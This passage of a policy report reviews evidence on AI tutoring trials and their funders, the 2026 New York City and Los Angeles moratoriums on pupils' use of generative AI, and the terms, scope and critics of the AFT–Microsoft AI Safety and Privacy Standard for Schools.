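Results have been better in some programmes where an adult directs how pupils use AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They set the objectives, gave pupils structured prompts and led class discussions, while pupils worked with the AI in pairs. The 2026 trial involved 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already strong at maths gained more.

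The AI may not account for all of the benefit, since working in pairs and discussing the results could have helped without it. To find out, researchers would need a group that had the same lessons without Gemini. The result is also weak evidence about the Guided Learning that Google plans to offer American schools in Search, because pupils could use it with no teacher present.

The World Bank has also reported gains from a programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided pupils' use of Microsoft's Copilot after school. That trial has a similar weakness, because the comparison pupils did not get the extra sessions. The trial is not among the 52 studies in the Stanford review.

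Supervision was even closer in a British trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's AI designed for teaching. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted for 165 pupils at five secondary schools, and rewrote any they would not have sent themselves. Pupils helped by the supervised AI then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). This is encouraging evidence for AI as a tutor's assistant, but it does not show that pupils could safely use the system alone.

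Microsoft accepts some of this. Justin Spelhaug, who runs its work with schools, said that AI can hinder pupils' progress when they use it "in a casual way" without teachers' oversight (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, December 2026). Given this view, Microsoft has reason to judge a school programme by how pupils use the tool rather than by how many have an account.

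### Who ran and paid for the studies

Google helped to run both trials with the clearest gains for pupils:

| Study and date | AI tested | Main result | Who ran or funded it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, autumn 2023 | GPT-4 | 17% lower test scores with the ordinary chatbot, no difference with the tutor | Researchers mainly from the University of Pennsylvania | Bastani; KQED |
| England, summer 2024 | ChatGPT | 25 minutes of planning saved a week | Education Endowment Foundation and Hg Foundation | Roy |
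| Turkey, spring 2025 | GPT-4o | Less motivated pupils, no average change in exam scores | University of Pennsylvania researchers | Sungu |
| Tennessee, 2024–26 | Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Smith Richardson Foundation, Canadian research councils and the poverty research centre J-PAL | Oreopoulos and Low |
| England, autumn 2025 | Aila | 49 minutes of planning saved a week | Education Endowment Foundation | Education Endowment Foundation |
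| UK, published 2025 | LearnLM | 5.5 percentage points more new problems solved | Google and Eedi, a maths platform | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* |
| Sierra Leone, published 2026 | Gemini | 0.258 standard deviations | Google and Fab AI | Walker |

Company money could explain why Google's trials had more favourable results, but so could the way the AI was used. Google's trials put teachers or tutors in charge of it, while the less favourable trials mostly left pupils or teachers to use it as they liked. To separate the two explanations, an independent team would have to repeat one of Google's trials under the same conditions.

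Some of the other evidence has indirect links to the industry. Google.org, the Walton Family Foundation and the Overdeck Family Foundation helped fund the Stanford review, and the reviewers used Google's Gemini to make a first selection of papers. People then checked that selection, and the review's cautious conclusions give little sign that Google's money influenced them. The Walton Family Foundation was also Gallup's partner for both surveys of teachers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose project supplies curriculum data for Claude for Teachers, provides some of the funding for Education Week's ed tech coverage, though the newspaper says it keeps full editorial control.

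Publication bias may be a bigger problem than any single sponsor. If ten teams test a useless chatbot, one may find a gain by chance, and if only that team publishes, the chatbot looks effective. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a re-analysis of 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), found strong evidence of severe publication bias. A critique on the website of the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) cites a separate examination, which found that none of the meta-analyses it covered provided a valid basis for their claims. According to NEPC, a journal retracted a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan that influential people had shared as evidence for promoting AI in education.

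The Stanford reviewers' stricter standards exclude many weak studies. Of the 868 papers added to their collection between the two versions of the review, only 32 qualified. But the reviewers can't include disappointing trials that companies or universities never published.

The English trial is good evidence that ChatGPT can save science teachers time, but it did not test OpenAI's free accounts or its courses. Nobody has published a trial of the Academy, Google's AI Educator Series or Microsoft Elevate that measures whether teachers' work improves or their pupils learn more. A district that accepts free accounts and a three-hour workshop is therefore relying on studies of other arrangements, often in other countries.

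Such trials would not be expensive compared with the companies' pledges. The Education Endowment Foundation's grant for the Aila trial was £433,589. Companies could also help independent researchers by sharing data, as Khan Academy did when it gave Oreopoulos and Low records showing how rarely pupils asked its tutor for help.

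## Contracts, bans and other limits set by schools and unions

Without such trials, some school systems have restricted pupils' use of AI until they know more. On 2 September 2026 the two largest American districts, New York City and Los Angeles, each announced a temporary ban on pupils' use of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. A week later the AFT and Microsoft announced the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard), a contract that lets schools keep using AI but limits what a company may do with their data.

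### New York City's moratorium

Both districts had banned ChatGPT before. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022 and New York a month later, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

In March 2026 New York proposed rules that would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. The backlash was so strong that the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer. Much of the pressure came from the AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, students and teachers that wanted a complete ban. Some of its members belong to a rank-and-file caucus of the UFT.

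The unions' leaders also claimed some credit. The AFT described the city as "adopting our framework", but the city went further than the union's May 2026 programme, which would have kept student-facing AI out of elementary schools only. The moratorium covers 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It lasts for the 2026–27 school year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade.

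Press reports disagree about high schools. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, described the ban as covering elementary and middle schools, while Sparks wrote that it also reached most high schools. The official policy, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, ends the moratorium at eighth grade but allows older pupils only "limited, guided use". They may use generative AI in three main settings:

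- two compulsory 45-minute lessons on how AI works and when to use it
- career programmes that require particular AI tools, under a teacher's supervision
- five pilot projects, for which any high school may apply

The pilots can include at most 50,000 pupils. If 600,000 pupils make up two-thirds of the city's total, the remaining third, roughly 300,000, are in high school, so at most about one in six of them can take part. Most of the others will have little or no regular access to AI in class, which may be what Sparks meant.

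The chipmaker Intel supplies one of the five pilot tools, and none carries the name of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Pupils use most of the tools briefly, with 15 minutes a week for Quill, which teaches close reading and using evidence in writing, and 20 for Edia, which coaches pupils through maths problems. In all grades, the policy exempts assistive technology that pupils with disabilities need and tools that English learners need to follow lessons.

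Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide which pupils move up a grade. The policy also forbids schools and staff to accept gifts from vendors, including free software that would otherwise cost money. Few other rules anywhere address giveaways directly. The ban could cover the free teacher accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, depending on whether the city thinks they would otherwise cost money.

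The city promised an exhaustive review of all classroom technology, including evidence that each product helps pupils learn. Its approval process currently checks only privacy and security, and the district says it is still building the capacity to judge bias and teaching value. The moratorium coalition complains that the policy lacks measures for evaluating tools, and objects to the pilots and the loose limits on staff. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, praised the policy but wants high school pupils to have more time with AI in future. Its president will join parents, teachers, union representatives and others on the panel advising the city on what to do next. The panel's recommendations are due in April 2027.

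### Los Angeles's wider ban

Senior administrators imposed the Los Angeles moratorium, which covers every grade, without a vote by the elected school board. They acted in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at the first meeting of their AI committee, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and had to rewrite their speeches to thank the district instead. Nick Melvoin, a board member, did not oppose the ban but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

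Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The new rule stops an estimated 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district laptops and tablets, according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Teachers may still use AI on district devices. Officials told the committee that the rule would last until further notice, but the district later confirmed to K-12 Dive that it covered the 2026–27 school year. The committee plans to meet until April 2027 and recommend a permanent policy.

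The district enforces the ban with Lightspeed, a filter on Chromebooks that blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. The filter also works on a pupil's own device if the pupil signs in to a district profile. Pupils can still do homework with a chatbot on a personal account.

Such a filter can also miss AI inside a product that schools use for something else. Klein called a complete ban "very difficult" to carry out because companies are adding AI to so many digital tools. In Los Angeles, Google's AI summaries stayed in pupils' search results for more than ten weeks after the moratorium began, until the district blocked them too.

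Other districts may follow. In September, candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Whether the bans last longer than those of 2022 and 2023 probably depends on the parents' groups, which are now much better organised.

### State limits

Most of the new state laws limit screens rather than AI. Iowa, for example, caps digital instruction in the early grades at 60 minutes a day, twice the maximum that New York City recommends for third to fifth graders.

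A time cap is easy to explain and hard for a company to avoid by changing a default setting. It is also a crude way to limit AI. Under Iowa's cap alone, a pupil could spend the whole hour with a chatbot, and that would count the same as an hour of well-tested maths exercises. Tennessee leaves the details to its districts, while Utah's ban on AI grading targets AI directly.

New York State's Education Law 2-d limits how companies use student data. It requires every vendor that works with New York City's schools to sign an agreement on student information, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognised security standards. The Standard, by contrast, binds only the companies that choose to sign it.

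### What the Standard requires

Brad Smith of Microsoft and Randi Weingarten of the AFT signed the Standard on 7 September 2026. Weingarten signed for the Academy. The 31-page agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), sets out ten principles:

| Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | No use of student or staff data to improve AI models, with an exception for safety |
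| 2. Data minimisation | Collect only what the product needs; no biometrics, keystroke logging or long-term profiles without the district's written approval |
| 3. Customer ownership | No sale or advertising use; districts can export and delete their data |
| 4. Human oversight | People must be able to review AI decisions; no companion features |
| 5. Accountability | Outside audits, notice of breaches within 72 hours, contractual remedies |
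| 6. Security | Encryption, limits on staff access, yearly tests by outside experts |
| 7. Transparency for families | Plain-language guides within 90 days |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | Accessible products and an independent study paid for by the company |
| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Notice and control of important new features; free export when changing supplier |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | Permanent bans on training with school data and selling it |

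The training ban covers prompts, answers, uploaded files and data from which the company has removed names, as well as data collected before the company signed. Under the safety exception, a company may use the minimum data necessary to detect or prevent harm, such as self-harm, bullying, grooming or a cyberattack. If a pupil writes about suicide, for example, the company could use the message to improve its system for spotting pupils in danger, but not to make the chatbot better at marking essays.

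That boundary may be hard to check, because the Standard allows a company to build safety functions into a larger model that also does other things. The company has the burden of proving that it used the data only for safety, and the Academy can ask for a yearly statement to that effect, signed by a senior officer.

A company must tell a district about a data breach within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. A district could therefore hear of a breach months after it happened if the company was slow to notice it.

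The company has more time to delete data than to report a breach. If a district orders deletion on 1 March, the company has 180 days, until 28 August, to remove the data from its active systems. It also has up to 180 days to clear backups, and the text is unclear on whether the two periods run at the same time. The company may keep some data longer for legal or safety reasons.

The principles last for two years and continue only if both sides renew them in writing. A company can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. If the Academy expels a company, the protections remain in any district contract that includes them. The text is less clear about a company that leaves voluntarily, so a district would be wise to specify in its own contract how long the protections last.

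### Remedies

A district that has put the protections into its contract can end the contract if the company commits a serious breach and does not fix it. The district can also seek damages, though the Standard sets no amount.

The Academy's process is slower. It must first discuss the problem with the company and allow a "reasonable" time for repairs, and it cannot expel the company for incomplete repairs while the company is working diligently on them. If the breach continues, the Academy or the AFT can end the company's participation and announce that publicly, usually after giving the company five business days to comment. In an emergency, such as unlawful disclosure of data, the Academy, the union or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop it.

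Parents are not parties to the agreement, which expressly prevents outsiders from enforcing the promises about guides for families and the independent study. A parent who thinks a company has misused a child's data would therefore generally have to persuade the district to act or rely on existing law.

The promised study could still be useful. The agreement requires each company to pay for peer-reviewed research, within 12 months, on how its school AI performs for different groups of pupils. The company has no say in who does the research or what the researchers publish. The agreement does not require a study of whether pupils learn more, but the same arrangement could work for that too.

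### How a district adopts the Standard

A district must already have an agreement with the company for an education product, because the Standard adds terms to that agreement. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet, districts could add the protections to new or existing agreements from 1 November 2026 without renegotiating or renewing them. In practice a district would:

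1. ask the company to include the Standard's protections
2. add them to its licence or data privacy agreement, in the same words or equivalent ones
3. state which document applies if two of them conflict
4. set its own rules on how long the product keeps data, what it remembers about pupils and which grades can use it

The fourth step requires some work from the district. For instance, the company must provide controls for turning off memory, but the district has to use them. When Microsoft handles data on a school's behalf, the district is also responsible for obtaining any parental consent required for children under 13.

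Smith said the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). But the agreement he signed applies the principles to a customer "who has opted in". Microsoft may voluntarily treat every district as if it had opted in, but a district that wants to enforce the terms should get them in writing.

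The AFT says the Standard automatically applies to existing district agreements for Anthropic's Claude for Teachers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools*, 2026). But Anthropic's signed copy contains the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's, so Anthropic may have promised more than the common text requires.

### One essay, two products

The Standard applies to AI products that are "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators and are used under an agreement between the school and the company. It excludes general tools for office work, communication, search and cloud computing, even if a school licenses them.

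Suppose a district has adopted the Standard and uses two products from the same company, a reading tutor made for schools and a general office assistant for staff emails and document summaries. A teacher uploads a pupil's essay to the reading tutor and asks for feedback. The essay is now student data, so the company may not use it to train a model except under the safety exception, must delete it when the district asks and must report a breach within 72 hours.

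The teacher then pastes the same essay into the office assistant to draft a letter to the pupil's parents. The essay is just as sensitive, but the Standard does not cover the assistant, so it gives the district none of these rights. Other contract terms or FERPA, the federal law on education records, may provide similar protection. But the district would have to check those separately, and the teacher may not know that the two products come under different rules.

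The distinction is hard to apply to Microsoft's own products. The company sells Copilot to offices as well as schools, and the published agreement does not list which versions count as educational. It does name Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practise public speaking. Addendum C exempts both from the second principle's list of prohibited practices, presumably because they have to analyse pupils' voices. A district that relies on Copilot should ask Microsoft for a written list of covered products before assuming the Standard protects everything its staff use.

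Nor does the Standard cover free accounts that teachers open without their district, because there is no agreement between the school and the company.

### Usage data and product improvement

The Standard bars companies from using school data for product development, but has looser rules for telemetry (technical data about how people use a product). The company must first remove identifying details so that nobody could reasonably link the data to a student or teacher. It may then link the data to a particular district to fix faults, plan capacity and "make product improvements". It may not use telemetry to train generative models, advertise, build profiles of students or infer their behaviour.

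For example, if telemetry showed that 40% of a district's pupils closed a reading exercise after the third question, the company could shorten the exercise for all its customers. It could not train a chatbot on the pupils' answers, because the answers are student data. Concluding that the pupils left because they were bored might count as inferring behaviour, but the agreement does not define the term.

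A company may not use school data to improve "any AI model", but the telemetry clause mentions only generative models. A company could therefore argue that it may use telemetry to train a non-generative model, such as one that predicts which exercises pupils will abandon.

AI models might identify some pupils even from data without names, though Sparks reported that nobody had yet tested this on student data. The risk is probably smaller for records of clicks and errors than for essays, but a district would find it hard to verify that the company had removed enough identifying information.

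Allowing product improvement is reasonable, since schools want companies to fix faulty software, but it also gives companies some commercial benefit from pupils' use.

### Who has signed

Anthropic became the second company to sign, in an agreement the AFT announced on 10 November. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said the company's work in education was possible only if teachers, students and school systems trusted it.

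OpenAI, the Academy's other funder, was negotiating in September but does not appear to have signed by early December. Weingarten also told Google about the agreement before its announcement, hoping the company would join, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). Google did not respond when asked whether it would offer similar protections.

Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, has not yet joined the Standard and so is not bound by it. The Standard also excludes search products, so even if Google joined, the AI in Google Search, which is the subject of Google's dispute with districts, would probably not be covered.

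Microsoft has not met every requirement either. It does not expect to obtain one of the required certifications, for managing AI systems, until the end of 2027, nearly 16 months into the two-year term, though the agreement allows this delay. It published its guide for parents on 2 December, four days before the 90-day deadline.

By then, Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the Standard to their contracts. That is about 0.2% of the country's 13,000 districts, and expressing interest does not mean they adopted it. However, the terms had been available for only a month, and many districts may have no Microsoft education product that uses AI.

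### Critics and replies

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, called the Standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not adequately address AI's effects on pupils' learning and wellbeing. That is too broad, since its ban on companion features and its rules on self-harm do concern wellbeing. But she is right that a chatbot could follow every privacy rule and still do pupils' homework for them.

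Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the safety provisions meaningful but thought they would work only if all the AI companies signed. He also worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a product. Fairplay wants schools to stop using generative AI for five years, until researchers can establish whether it is safe and useful.

Some trials have found gains when teachers direct the use of AI products, so Golin went too far when he said there was "no evidence" that they are effective teaching tools for children. His argument in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* is stronger: schools were in no position to enforce the contract, and regulators should do so instead. He wanted a law that state attorneys general and private citizens could enforce. Few small districts could afford to sue Microsoft, and many would struggle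 even to find out that it had broken the terms.

Amelia Vance, the student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that the Standard was far from the first industry-led effort of its kind. This casts doubt on the AFT's description of it as "first-of-its-kind", but the Standard's audits and district remedies could still make it stronger than a voluntary promise.

The unions and Microsoft agree that legislation would be better. Weingarten argued that neither Congress nor the states had acted and that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". Spelhaug said companies had a special responsibility to adopt such rules until lawmakers caught up. Neither reply explains why a district should use AI with pupils at all, though the Standard does not require districts to do so. Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports both the contract and New York's moratorium. He wants trained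 teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting the ban.

The union also has a conflict of interest, because the companies that sign the Standard help to fund the Academy. *An Uncomfortable Union* attacked the AFT's ties to AI companies before the Standard existed, and the objection is at least as serious now that the union has to enforce rules against its donors. If the union expelled Microsoft, for example, the Academy could lose its largest donor. The Standard also requires that if a school or user sues the Academy or the AFT over a company's education product, the company must defend them and pay any damages.

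No public evidence shows that the funding weakened the terms. They exclude office tools and make expelling a company slow, which favours Microsoft, but a union with no financial ties might have made the same concessions to get an agreement signed. The AFT has also asked for bans that would keep its donors' products away from young pupils. Districts can enforce their own contracts without the union's permission, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. The Academy could reduce it further by letting an independent body decide whether a company has broken the rules.
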